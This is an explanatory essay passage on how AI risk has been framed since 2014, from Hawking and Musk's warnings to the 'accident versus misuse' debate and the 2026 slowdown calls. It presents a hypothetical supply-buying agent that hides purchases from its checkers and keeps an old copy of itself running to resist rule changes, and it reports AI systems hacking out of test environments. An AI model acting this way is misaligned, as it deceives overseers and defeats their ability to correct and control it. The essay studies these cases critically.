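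Alfonseca and colleagues tried to turn such doubts into a proof. Their argument assumes a checker that can always tell whether a program would harm people. Someone could then write a program that runs any second program and does something harmful only if the second one finishes. Checking this combination would reveal whether the second program ever finishes. Turing had proved in 1936 that no method can determine that for every program, so such a checker cannot exist.

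The proof is correct, but its practical implications are narrower than the paper's title suggests. It rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible program, while leaving engineers free to prove that a particular program is safe or refuse to run one they cannot check. Alfonseca and colleagues answer that such checks work only for restricted programs, which would be too limited to solve problems like epidemics and poverty.

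Famous people brought the subject to a much wider public. In 2014 the physicist Stephen Hawking and three co-authors, including the AI researcher Stuart Russell, wrote in *The Huffington Post* that creating AI would be the biggest event in human history and might also be the last. That December Hawking told the BBC that AI would supersede humans. His reason, as reported in Sherman's *Many scientists dismiss the fear of robots* (2015), was that machines could redesign themselves far faster than humans could evolve, which is the idea behind Good's intelligence explosion.

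Elon Musk, who ran Tesla and SpaceX, compared AI research to "summoning the demon". After reading *Superintelligence*, he tweeted that humanity might be only the "biological boot loader" for superintelligence, according to an essay by Paul Ford excerpted in Longreads. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main software. Proudfoot (2015), in *Mocking AI Panic*, quotes Musk's warning that escaping to Mars would not help because "the AI will chase us there pretty quickly". In January 2015 Bill Gates, co-founder of Microsoft, told Reddit users that he agreed with Musk and did not understand why some people were unconcerned.

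The open letter of that month was much calmer and called for research to make AI systems robust and beneficial. *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), a notice from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, counted over 70 AI scientists and safety researchers among the early signatories. The signatories included Russell, all three founders of DeepMind, Microsoft research director Eric Horvitz, Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hawking and Musk.

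People could sign without expecting a catastrophe. Two months later Sherman listed Horvitz, who had signed, among those who thought the fears were overblown, and quoted him as saying that he fundamentally did not think people would lose control of AI.

Musk cited the letter's signatories when he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation in Massachusetts. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important", he said in the announcement, which Robohub reprinted in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Most of the money was for technical research. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* reports that the institute chose 37 projects, including a $136,000 study of how to keep AI weapons under human control. The letter had asked for systems that do what people want, but anyone who read only that headline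 would have thought the danger was evil AI.

### Thirty years of the *New York Times*

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, tried to measure how coverage had changed. Horvitz had also signed the letter. They collected every article the *New York Times* published between January 1986 and May 2016, more than 3 million, and picked out the paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in total.

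Three paid online workers rated each paragraph on five-point scales for how relevant it was to AI and how optimistic or pessimistic it was about AI's future. They also marked whether it expressed any of a list of hopes and concerns. One concern was that humans would lose control of powerful AI systems, with Skynet as an example. Fast and Horvitz then dropped paragraphs of low relevance and grouped the rest by article and year.

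Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the 30 years, and still outnumbered them when coverage surged. But the share of AI articles that mentioned fear of losing control more than tripled between the 1980s and the end of the period. Worries about jobs also rose sharply, while complaints that AI was making too little progress became less common.

The figures for losing control rest on only 231 mentions in 30 years, and a mention counted if even one worker marked it. Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI. About 81 percent of the paragraphs marked by at least one worker did express that concern. Requiring two votes removed the errors but also lost 41 percent of the genuine cases. The looser rule probably inflates the totals, but it would distort the trend only if workers made more errors with recent articles than with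 old ones. Reddit posts from 2010 to 2015, classified by a program trained on the workers' ratings, showed a similar trend.

Coverage of AI began to rise steeply in late 2009, three years before the ImageNet result and almost five before *Superintelligence*. Fast and Horvitz note, without claiming to know the cause, that the rise followed new progress with neural networks and a front-page story about a meeting at Asilomar, California, where computer scientists had debated whether to limit research that might lead to a loss of human control. Horvitz had co-chaired the Asilomar study and so had helped start the public discussion he later measured.

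The study only partly supports the view that fear shifted from malfunction to hostile machines. It found that fear of losing control grew, but its list of concerns, which included jobs, weapons, lack of ethics and slow progress, had no category for AI that breaks down. It therefore cannot show whether fear of losing control replaced fear of malfunction.

### What the sceptics said

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the best-known reply to the warnings. In a 2015 interview reported in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not work on overpopulation on Mars. Both might become serious problems in hundreds or thousands of years, he said, but he did not know how to work on them productively now. He repeated the comparison at a conference in San Francisco on 9 March 2016, the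 date of AlphaGo's first win over Lee. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to committees on the subject but said "I don't want to be on it".

Ng's argument depended on the limits of AI at the time. He wrote in *Chief Scientist at Baidu, Andrew Ng, Explains* that almost all of deep learning's value still came from supervised learning, in which a system learns from examples labelled by people. That premise no longer holds. By December 2026 AI agents were carrying out long tasks from ordinary written instructions, and few specialists would now speak of thousands of years. The claim that nobody could do useful work on the problem was already doubtful in 2016, because the boat race let researchers study a harmless version of it.

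According to Stanford Graduate School of Business (2017), Ng also thought that talk of evil AI was hiding the more serious problem of people losing their jobs. The concern about jobs becomes stronger as machines improve.

In 2016 Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI, asked fellows of the main American association for AI research when they thought superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 responses, 41 percent of those he asked. None chose the next 10 years, 7.5 percent chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5 percent more than 25 years, and 25 percent never. Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity.

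Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied to Etzioni in MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*. Etzioni had asked when superintelligence would come but not whether it would be dangerous. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" and was still worried. In a survey that Bostrom cited, more than half of the leading researchers who answered gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure combines bad outcomes with existential catastrophe, so it does not show how many feared extinction.

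Dafoe and Russell also recalled that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed atomic energy as "moonshine" in 1933, less than a day before Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction. The example shows that an eminent sceptic can be badly wrong, but eminent AI enthusiasts have been wrong too. Dafoe and Russell's better point was that a danger can be worth preparing for even if it is decades away, and that nobody would apply Etzioni's 25-year limit to climate change.

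Etzioni answered that his article offered new data, and he agreed with Dafoe and Russell that the media had misrepresented Bostrom's work. His respondents were right about the first 10 years, since superintelligence had not arrived by late 2026. Their other answers remain open until 2041 or later. In 2020 Etzioni proposed watching for warning signs, or "canaries", that human-level AI was near. *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that there might be too little time between the signs and its arrival.

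Some sceptics feared malfunctions more. Michael Littman, a computer scientist at Brown University, told readers of Sherman's article to worry about trading programs that crash the economy and power grids that overreact and black out large areas. He considered "computers suddenly waking up and turning on us" unrealistic. Dafoe and Russell did not expect that either. They wrote that the risk comes from a machine that pursues badly specified objectives more intelligently than the people who set them, and that this requires no malevolent consciousness. Ng's objection to fears of "killer robots" and Littman's to fears of waking computers may answer Musk's warning, but they do not address Wiener's argument about badly specified objectives.

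The philosopher Diane Proudfoot argued that the alarm of 2015 repeated the newspaper scares of the 1940s, which Turing had answered with gentle mockery. She thought the main change was how far and fast alarm could spread, since Musk had 1.7 million followers on Twitter. Oxford University Press made the same comparison in 2018, setting one of Musk's tweets beside Lord Mountbatten's 1946 speech.

Proudfoot was right that the fear was old and that its wording had hardly changed. She also wrote that commentators usually overstated the progress of AI since Turing's day, a claim that has held up poorly. The newspapers of 1946 were frightened of computers that could only do arithmetic, but the same fear could still be right about a later machine. Proudfoot saw a serious side to Turing's humour. He told BBC listeners that speakers on the subject usually reassured their audience that a machine could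 never imitate some human quality, but said, "I cannot offer any such comfort".

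## Whether "accident" is the right word for a system that pursues the wrong goal

In 2016, while Etzioni, Dafoe and Russell argued in public about superintelligence, Amodei and colleagues at Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley tried to make the subject less dramatic. Writing for people who build machine-learning systems, they noted that most public discussion of AI accidents had concentrated on extreme cases, such as a superintelligent machine with a badly chosen objective. They thought such cases were unnecessary to the discussion and could make it vague and speculative.

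"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" defines an accident as a case where a designer has a task in mind, perhaps only loosely, and the system built for it does something harmful and unexpected. This can happen without a malfunction. The designer may have written down the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. For example, a cleaning robot should throw out sweet wrappers and keep a lost phone, but it cannot ask people about every item it finds. Learning can also go wrong when the objective is right, as when the robot experiments with mopping and puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.

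This language suited the purpose because every branch of engineering has accidents, and people can want fewer of them without believing in superintelligence. The paper could even mention a robot that stops people from switching it off, and call this an interesting problem in its own right, without evoking Skynet. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) still cites the definition as an influential statement of what the field is for.

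It also assumes that the designer meant well and that the trouble lies in the design. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024) tested three of the original paper's categories against real cases. In one, the Uber crash of 2018, engineers had turned off the emergency brake and the test driver had been looking at her phone. Uber's managers could review their drivers' behavior but rarely did, and federal investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the car failed to tell the white side of a truck from the sky. The driver could have braked at any time, but he had come to rely on the automation. Both companies were in effect testing unfinished products on public roads, so some failures were to be expected.

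Raji and Dobbe added that companies sometimes foresee harm to outsiders and accept it. They chose a few cases to fit the categories, so their paper cannot show how common this is. But a list of design errors clearly doesn't cover a manager who never looks at the recordings.

### "AI accidents" as a way to be taken seriously

The word "accident" was in use by 1984, when the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky warned in an afterword to Vernor Vinge's novel *True Names* that the more freedom people give a servant to choose its methods, the more they expose themselves to "accidents and incidents". In 2012 Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, said that in his gloomier moods he thought an AI accident was more likely to kill him than cancer or heart disease.

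In 2017 a member of the effective altruism movement, which tries to work out how to do the most good, proposed that everyone worried about AI talk to policymakers about "AI accidents" instead of "AI risk". The phrase "AI risk" made people picture a hostile superintelligence, and sceptics then dismissed the whole subject. "AI accidents" would put small and large disasters on one scale. Court software that had picked up racial bias from its training data might be at the bottom, followed by the market crash of May 2010, a household robot that cooks the cat when told to cook something for dinner, and finally the paperclip machine. Sceptics and worriers would then disagree only about how far up the scale to look. A junior official could also raise the subject with a superior without mentioning extinction.

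Others in the movement worried that AI researchers might agree to prevent accidents while thinking only of self-driving cars, which would hide the real dispute about superintelligence. Funding might also go to the wrong work. Chemists had relabelled their work as nanotechnology when that was fashionable, and most of robotics could pass as accident prevention because robots often bump into things. Another critic thought the word misdescribed the danger, because an accident sounds like a single departure from a system's normal behaviour, whereas the fear was of a system whose normal behaviour is destructive. Perrow had used the word more broadly to include disasters that a system's design makes inevitable, but most people don't know that usage.

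A survey could have shown whether the phrase would have won over officials. One participant suggested trying the phrase on AI researchers, but the discussion went ahead without any such evidence.

### Accident, misuse and structure

By 2019 many analysts were dividing the dangers of AI into accidents and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to one person whose behaviour could have prevented the harm, either a criminal who needs a different motive or less access, or an engineer who needs more patience or skill. They argued that in many situations, changing one person's behaviour would barely change the risk.

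Their historical example was the European railway system before the First World War. The trains ran as their builders intended, and nobody misused them. But the timetables interlocked so tightly that governments had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which may have helped turn a crisis into a war. Historians still dispute how much the railways mattered. AI might have a similar effect if it became good at finding hidden missile submarines. A country that feared losing its ability to strike back might attack early in a crisis, even if every AI system involved worked perfectly.

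*Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post by Whittlestone and a colleague, treats structure as a way of looking at any risk rather than as a third category beside accidents and misuse. Accidents and misuse can both have structural causes, so it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. One reader objected to the post's use of "accident" for a case in which people had made cars less safe, since they had surely realised what they were doing and had put looking good ahead of safety. The reply largely conceded the point, noting that when things go wrong, the cause may be malice, incompetence or bad incentives, and is often a mixture of all three.

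Policy analysts nevertheless kept the word "accident". *AI Accidents* (Arnold and Toner, 2021), a brief for American policymakers from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts accidents into failures of robustness, specification and assurance. It illustrates the first two with invented blackouts. In one, an engineer accidentally puts simulated data into a live feed, and software that runs power stations takes the data to mean there is a surplus of electricity and shuts several stations down. This is a failure of robustness because unusual input makes the system malfunction, much as a simulated attack did at NORAD in 1979. The other blackout is a failure of specification. The data are correct, but the software wears out the turbines by running them to capture high prices during a heat wave, because its objective leaves out wear and tear.

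A failure of assurance means that people cannot adequately monitor or control the system while it runs. In one of Arnold and Toner's stories, ambulance dispatchers notice that software is sending every patient in New York to a few hospitals in Queens, but they do nothing because its odd decisions have always turned out well before. Arnold and Toner also wrote that a system might "actively resist being controlled", either by design or because it learned to during training. They therefore counted a system's resistance to its operators as an accident, in the same category as people trusting a system too much.

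Arnold and Toner saw competition as making accidents more likely. Boeing had rushed to develop its 737 MAX airliner to compete with an Airbus model, and two of the aircraft crashed, killing hundreds of people. They proposed remedies from aviation and other industries with long experience of accidents: a shared record of accidents and near misses, common tests, and more money for safety research. In a summary published with the brief, their research centre referred to the growing cost of "malfunctions", although the software in the heat wave did exactly what its objective required.

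### Krueger's objection and the replies

The machine-learning researcher David Krueger (2023) argued in a January LessWrong post, *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), that neither word describes the most likely route to disaster. "Accident" suggests that nobody could have foreseen the harm. But AI developers have heard the warnings, and he did not think that good intentions or a failure to predict exactly what would go wrong would excuse them. Almost nobody wants to destroy the world, so "misuse", which suggests that someone intended the outcome, does not fit either.

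He expected ordinary selfishness instead. Most people will accept a small risk to everyone in return for a large benefit to themselves, and without regulation they will deploy a technology recklessly if most of the harm falls on others. He therefore thought the large majority of existential risk from AI was structural, as with climate change.

Many replies were about what "accident" means. John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, associated the word with an obvious danger that nobody had dealt with, which is how industrial accidents usually happen. Steven Byrnes pointed out that President Carter's commission on the accident at Three Mile Island had assigned plenty of blame. Rohin Shah, who later led the Google DeepMind research plan that separates mistakes from misalignment, observed that people call the 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing. He thought it was the word "structural"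 that suggested nobody was to blame. Krueger called this a good point but worried that "accident" would lead people to think developers only had to be more careful, when their incentives push them to be less careful.

One commenter supported his reading, noting that road-safety specialists are giving up "accident" because it suggests that nobody is at fault. Others struggled to find a replacement. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought "recklessness" would fail because researchers who did not feel reckless would conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

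Byrnes also defended the distinction itself. When he told newcomers that AI might kill everyone, they kept assuming he meant someone would order it to. He needed a term for a machine doing what its makers never wanted. Krueger answered that his main objection was to treating accident and misuse as the only two possibilities, and Byrnes agreed. If two countries fought a war with obedient AI systems and everyone died in the crossfire, Byrnes would call it neither an accident nor misuse. Krueger doubted that even "intended" was as clear as it looked, because "intentions are perhaps best thought of as incomplete specifications". The generals in such a war would have asked for victory without specifying that people should survive, much as Wiener had feared in 1960.

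The critics had the stronger argument about the meaning of "accident", since courts and commissions routinely blame people for accidents. But Krueger was right to object to dividing risks into accident and misuse, because disasters that everyone foresaw and nobody wanted are very common and fit neither category well.

A later post, *Proposal*, recommended the opposite policy of calling misalignment an accident risk as often as possible, by analogy with heavy machinery accidents. Like Byrnes, its author had found that people hear "existential risk" and think of misuse. The author guessed that the new term would raise the chance of a listener looking into the subject from about 10 percent to 30 percent, but based these numbers on two imaginary conversations.

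Its better argument was that safety standards don't let a factory run a dangerous machine just because an expert has a brilliant safety plan, the owner means well, or workers in China might lose their limbs to the same machine. Regulators who treated AI the same way would be dealing with the recklessness that worried Krueger, even if they kept the word "accident", which he disliked.

One reader replied that "accident" implies a safe path from which things occasionally stray, whereas AI systems may do harm unless people find a narrow way to prevent it. Another thought the word might fit the start of the disaster, but that what followed would be more like a war, because the danger comes from an opponent that makes plans. The comparison with machinery describes the makers' duties well but describes the AI system rather badly, since a metal press can crush a hand but does not look for a way around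 its guard.

### One case under eleven schemes

Critch and Russell's later classification hardly needs the word "accident", because it sorts harms to society by who was responsible and what they expected or intended. If no single group is mainly accountable for the technology, the harm comes from diffusion of responsibility. If a group is accountable but did not expect the technology to have a major effect on society, the result is "bigger than expected", as when a research prototype leaks. If the group expected a major effect but no serious danger, the result is "worse than expected". If it foresaw the danger and went ahead anyway, the category is willful indifference. Deliberate harm, by criminals or by a state, is weaponization.

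In a 2023 overview of catastrophic AI risks, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues divided the risks into malicious use, AI race, organisational risks and rogue AI. They put accidents under organisational risks, where the cause is a careless or overstretched institution, separate from machines that pursue goals of their own. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) makes a similar distinction. In an accident, people or machines cause harm without realising it, whereas a misaligned system "knowingly" acts against its developer's intent. The boat's circling in the lagoon would therefore count as an accident, because the system did not know it was meant to race. This distinction is difficult to apply because someone has to establish what a machine knows.

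The International AI Safety Reports of 2025 and 2026, by contrast, use "malfunction" broadly, for both loss of control and unreliable chatbots. A reader who takes the word in its everyday sense could easily conclude that a machine that evades control needs the same remedy as one that gets its facts wrong.

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, classified catastrophes by how fast they arrive rather than by intent. A decisive risk is the risk of an abrupt disaster, such as a takeover by a superintelligence. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller harms that weaken society until some shock causes an irreversible collapse. Her illustration of accumulative risk, set in 2040, does not need any machine to have the wrong goal. AI-made propaganda, hacked household devices, constant surveillance and mass unemployment have worn down people's trust in institutions and in one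 another. A cyberattack then blacks out power grids on three continents, and the weakened institutions cannot cope.

Kasirzadeh proposes central controls for decisive risks, like those on nuclear weapons, and a network of agencies for accumulative risks, which would monitor separate sectors and share their findings as financial regulators do. To the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity, she answers that the modern world is far more connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. That connection explains how a collapse would spread, but not why survivors could never rebuild.

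To compare the schemes, suppose a firm trains an AI agent to buy supplies for other companies. In trials, the agent twice hides purchases from the staff who check its work. The engineers report this, but the managers release the agent on schedule because a rival is about to launch a similar product. A month later, the staff try to change the agent's buying rules. The agent keeps a copy of its old version running elsewhere and goes on spending, and the firm needs three weeks and a lot of money to stop it.

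| Scheme | How it classifies the case | Where it directs attention |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accident | The objective and the training |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019 | Accident with structural causes | The race with the rival, as well as the design |
| Arnold and Toner, 2021 | Accident: a failure of assurance, and probably of specification | Monitoring and testing, with competition as a risk factor |
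| Krueger, 2023 | Neither accident nor misuse; mainly structural | Reckless release, and the incentives behind it |
| *Proposal* | Accident, as with heavy machinery | Rules for dangerous equipment |
| Critch and Russell, 2023 | Willful indifference if the managers foresaw serious harm to society; otherwise "worse than expected" or "bigger than expected" | What the managers knew |
| Hendrycks and colleagues, 2023 | Rogue AI, made likelier by an AI race and organisational failings | The machine's goals, then the firm and its rival |
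| Kasirzadeh, 2024 | Not existential by itself; possibly one step in an accumulative risk | How this failure combines with others |
| Shah and colleagues, 2025 | Misalignment, with structural causes | Training, permissions and monitoring |
| *The AI Risk Spectrum*, 2025 | Misalignment, if the agent knew that it was defying the firm | What the agent knew |
| International AI Safety Reports, 2025 and 2026 | Malfunction; loss of control only if three costly weeks count as extreme | Reliability and control of the system |

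Most of these answers are compatible. The agent had the wrong goal, the managers ignored a warning, and the rival's launch gave them a reason to ignore it. A scheme misleads when someone treats its answer as the whole explanation. An inspector who filed the case as a malfunction might order better tests, even though the existing tests had worked and caught the agent hiding purchases twice. The managers' emails could settle whether the managers were willfully indifferent, but would not help an engineer find out why the agent hid the purchases.

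### When the machine is the only actor

Deborah Johnson, a philosopher of technology, and the computer scientist Mario Verdicchio argued more generally in 2017 that talk of autonomous machines hides the people who design the systems, pay for them and decide where to use them. A program is autonomous if it runs without someone directing each step, but audiences tend to take the word to mean that it has a will of its own and that its makers can do nothing about it. Johnson and Verdicchio also complained that poor understanding of the technology gives futurists "a free hand to present misleading and sometimes contradictory scenarios", a line that Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) quote in *AI going rogue?*, a review of academic writing on existential risk from AI.

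The complaint applies well to a headline such as "AI system defies shutdown order", which leaves out whoever released the system, but it is a weaker reason to stop describing what machines do. The buying agent did hide its purchases, although nobody told it to, and the firm needs to know that to fix the agent. People can be fully responsible for a machine whose behaviour they did not choose, just as owners are responsible when their dog bites someone.

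Bareis and colleagues wanted to know what authors take for granted when they predict that AI will escape human control. In September 2024 they searched two large databases of academic journals and found 233 entries. After they removed duplicates and articles that mentioned the subject only in passing, 81 papers remained. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

Almost none of these papers discussed the conditions that AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, politics and the ownership of data centres. They usually treated AI as an independent agent whose abilities simply keep growing. Many compared machines with people as rivals, and a considerable share linked the loss of control to consciousness, sentience or a similar inner state. One predicted that AI would develop motives once it became aware of its own mortality. Exact figures were also common. One paper suggested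 that building AI agents out of language models could reduce the chance of an existential catastrophe from misalignment to about 0.05 percent. Bareis and colleagues argue that such numbers make speculation look like measurement and give its authors the status of experts.

They searched for phrases such as "rogue AI" and "human extinction", which would tend to bring up the more dramatic papers, and they did not count how many papers made each assumption. They also left out preprints, policy briefs and online forums, where most of the argument over "accident" took place, and they acknowledge that critics seem to publish elsewhere. The finding about consciousness does not weaken Wiener and Omohundro's case, because a bottle factory or a chess robot can do harm without feeling anything.

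The omission of companies and governments is more serious, because an author who leaves them out cannot say who might have prevented the disaster. One exception in the sample was Leggett, who argued that the corporate market was already a superhuman system for manipulating individuals, and that people had built it and given it the single goal of earning a return on capital.

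## Extinction warnings after ChatGPT, and whether they crowd out other harms

Most of the argument over the word "accident" was among specialists until OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Within six months, the heads of the leading AI companies had signed a public statement about human extinction, and critics were complaining that the subject drew attention away from harms AI was already causing.

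### From a pause to a ban

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had received $10 million from Musk in 2015, published an open letter. Musk, Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak were among those who signed it. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to step in if the laboratories refused. No leading laboratory paused. The signatories also asked whether people should let machines spread propaganda, take over all the jobs, and eventually outnumber, outsmart and replace humans. The last danger is a rival much like Butler's, but the signatories also blamed a race between laboratories, which is a structural risk.

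On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit run by Dan Hendrycks, published a one-sentence statement calling for "the risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it, along with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who had just left Google to speak freely. The statement did not propose a particular policy or specify how AI might cause extinction. Readers could assume whichever explanation they already believed, since nuclear war is a danger from weapons and a pandemic can begin by accident. This vagueness probably made the statement easier to sign.

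Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made a specific case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025. They argued that developers cannot choose the goals a system picks up in training, and that a superintelligence with almost any such goals would kill everyone. The superintelligence they describe is an indifferent rival, like the paperclip machine. They wanted an international treaty to stop work on superintelligence, enforced if necessary by attacks on data centres.

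A month later, the Future of Life Institute published a call to ban the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be safe and controllable, and the public strongly supports it. Hinton, Bengio and Wozniak signed. So did Steve Bannon, once Donald Trump's chief strategist, and Prince Harry and his wife Meghan. The call mentioned lost jobs, lost freedoms and national security as well as extinction, so people could support the ban without accepting Yudkowsky and Soares's argument. Altman, Hassabis and Amodei, who had signed the 2023 statement, did not sign this one.

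### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories included Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic. They wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that AI could then advance "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow AI down. Their joint statement warned that competition could lead to a loss of control, but it did not mention extinction.

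On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The post had 24.1 million views within two days, according to Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026). VandeHei and Allen reported in *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that two of his former colleagues backed him. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent and wrote that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, added that the most senior employees were generally the most worried.

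Coxon mainly blamed people, writing that the companies were "gambling with our lives" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). He thought OpenAI's staff had not grasped the stakes, while Anthropic's staff had but were racing anyway because they thought any rival would be less responsible. This is close to the recklessness that Krueger thought neither "accident" nor "misuse" could describe. Marks blamed commercial pressure too, but he also pointed to the AI systems themselves, which had recently hacked out of test environments and into real companies without being asked to.

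On 12 September Amodei published a 3,800-word essay calling for a global slowdown, independent auditors and international cooperation on rules. *Top A.I. Leaders Call for Slowing Down A.I. Development* (Isaac, 2026), in the *New York Times*, reported that Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed with him the same day. The four biggest laboratories took nine hours to come round to the idea, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported Amodei's warning that swarms of AI agents could take over the internet in as little as six months. He was asking for much less than a ban, however, and wrote that "Progress will still seem fast".

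Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) write in *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye* that public attention to AI risk surged that week. Their newsletter comes from the Center for AI Safety, which organised the 2023 statement.

### What changed in the news

In *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024) compared news coverage in the six months before and after ChatGPT's release. They collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites and picked out the 49,120 sentences that mentioned AI. A program then labelled each sentence with "semantic frames", which are standard situations with roles to fill. These are much narrower than the frames Entman wrote about. For example, a sentence in which artists warn against AI-made images fits the frame "warning", with the artists as speaker.

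The researchers also read 400 of the sentences with a danger-related frame, half from each period. Two people classified them independently, so some rows below give two figures.

| | Six months before ChatGPT | Six months after |
|---|---|---|
| Articles per month | 132 | 842 |
| Articles with at least one danger frame | 37.7% | 44.8% |
| Danger sentences in which AI is the source of the danger | 35% or 31% | 64% or 67.5% |
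| Danger sentences about a broad or unspecified threat from AI | 13% or 16% | 28% or 30.5% |
| Articles that mention artificial general intelligence | about 1.9% | about 1.9% |

Coverage became more alarmed, and the share of the "warning" frame roughly tripled. But Ryazanov and colleagues attribute much of the change to particular abuses such as fraud, and the rest to vague talk of "AI risks". Artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do a wide range of tasks as well as people, took up no larger share of the articles than before. An article can discuss extinction without using that term, so the last row is only a rough guide. The study also ended on 31 May 2023, one day after the extinction statement, so it missed nearly all coverage of the statement.

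After ChatGPT, the share of sentences in which journalists wrote as if AI had a mind, saying that it thinks, knows or speaks, fell from 3.2 to 2.3 percent. Before ChatGPT, more than a fifth of these sentences were versions of one cliché, about what AI "thinks" a celebrity will look like in old age. But because there was much more coverage overall, the total number of sentences treating AI as if it had a mind rose from 190 to 1,011, and an ordinary reader would have met them more often.

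Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, covered a longer period. They used a program to sort the vocabulary of 371,312 newspaper articles from 2018 to mid-2024, and of 1.39 million tweets from verified accounts up to April 2023, into topics of words with related meanings. One Twitter topic, labelled "existential risk", included "take over", "wipe out" and "singularity". The closest newspaper topic combined "doomsday" with "autonomous weapons" and "campaign to stop". Newspapers may therefore have linked doomsday more with weapons and Twitter users more with a takeover, though two short word lists are weak evidence.

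They also held 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. One of the main disputes they found was whether to slow AI down or speed it up. People who discussed the ethics of AI tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, and rarely weighed the two against each other. One man said he stopped listening whenever he heard a word like "catastrophic".

Anthis and colleagues suggest that a warning can backfire when people shorten it. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may reach an investor as "superintelligence is coming", which is a reason to invest. Altman once wrote that Yudkowsky was critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Anthis and colleagues add that their study cannot show what effect any description of AI has had.

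### The charge of distraction

The complaint that extinction talk distracts people is older than ChatGPT. *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, which draws on earlier interviews, quotes a scholar who said that thought experiments about superintelligence are vivid and easy to talk about, but that this does not make superintelligence the greatest risk.

In June 2023 the journal *Nature* published the best-known version of the argument that extinction warnings draw attention away from other harms. *Big bang, low bar*, a scholarly reply, quotes the *Nature* editors urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The editors argued that stories of an all-powerful machine encourage countries to race for it, and let a small group of technology executives dominate the discussion of risks and rules.

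*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects related points made by others. The AI researcher Timnit Gebru called the warnings a diversion by people who were investing in AI companies. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch wanted attention on known problems such as misinformation, biased systems and the loss of privacy. The philosopher David Thorstad argued that companies use the subject to appear responsible, and that politicians use it to hide their failure to deal with present harms.

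Swoboda and colleagues turn these complaints into a formal argument and then dispute its premises. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the investment and the fear. Executives have great influence over AI policy, as they do over policy in other industries, but in those industries they usually play risks down, as tobacco companies did. Interest in AI ethics, measured by internet searches and by funding for organisations that work on it, held steady or grew as extinction became a common subject.

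The paper concedes that some trade-offs are real. Removing prejudice from training data, for instance, may do little to prevent an AI takeover. Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, so the paper's verdict that the charge is "largely unsupported" comes partly from one side of the dispute.

The claim that extinction talk serves AI companies doesn't easily fit every company. Nick Clegg, then a senior executive at Meta, made the distraction argument when he said that existing problems deserved full attention and that he doubted futuristic predictions. That argument can also benefit a company that wants to avoid strict rules for its most powerful models.

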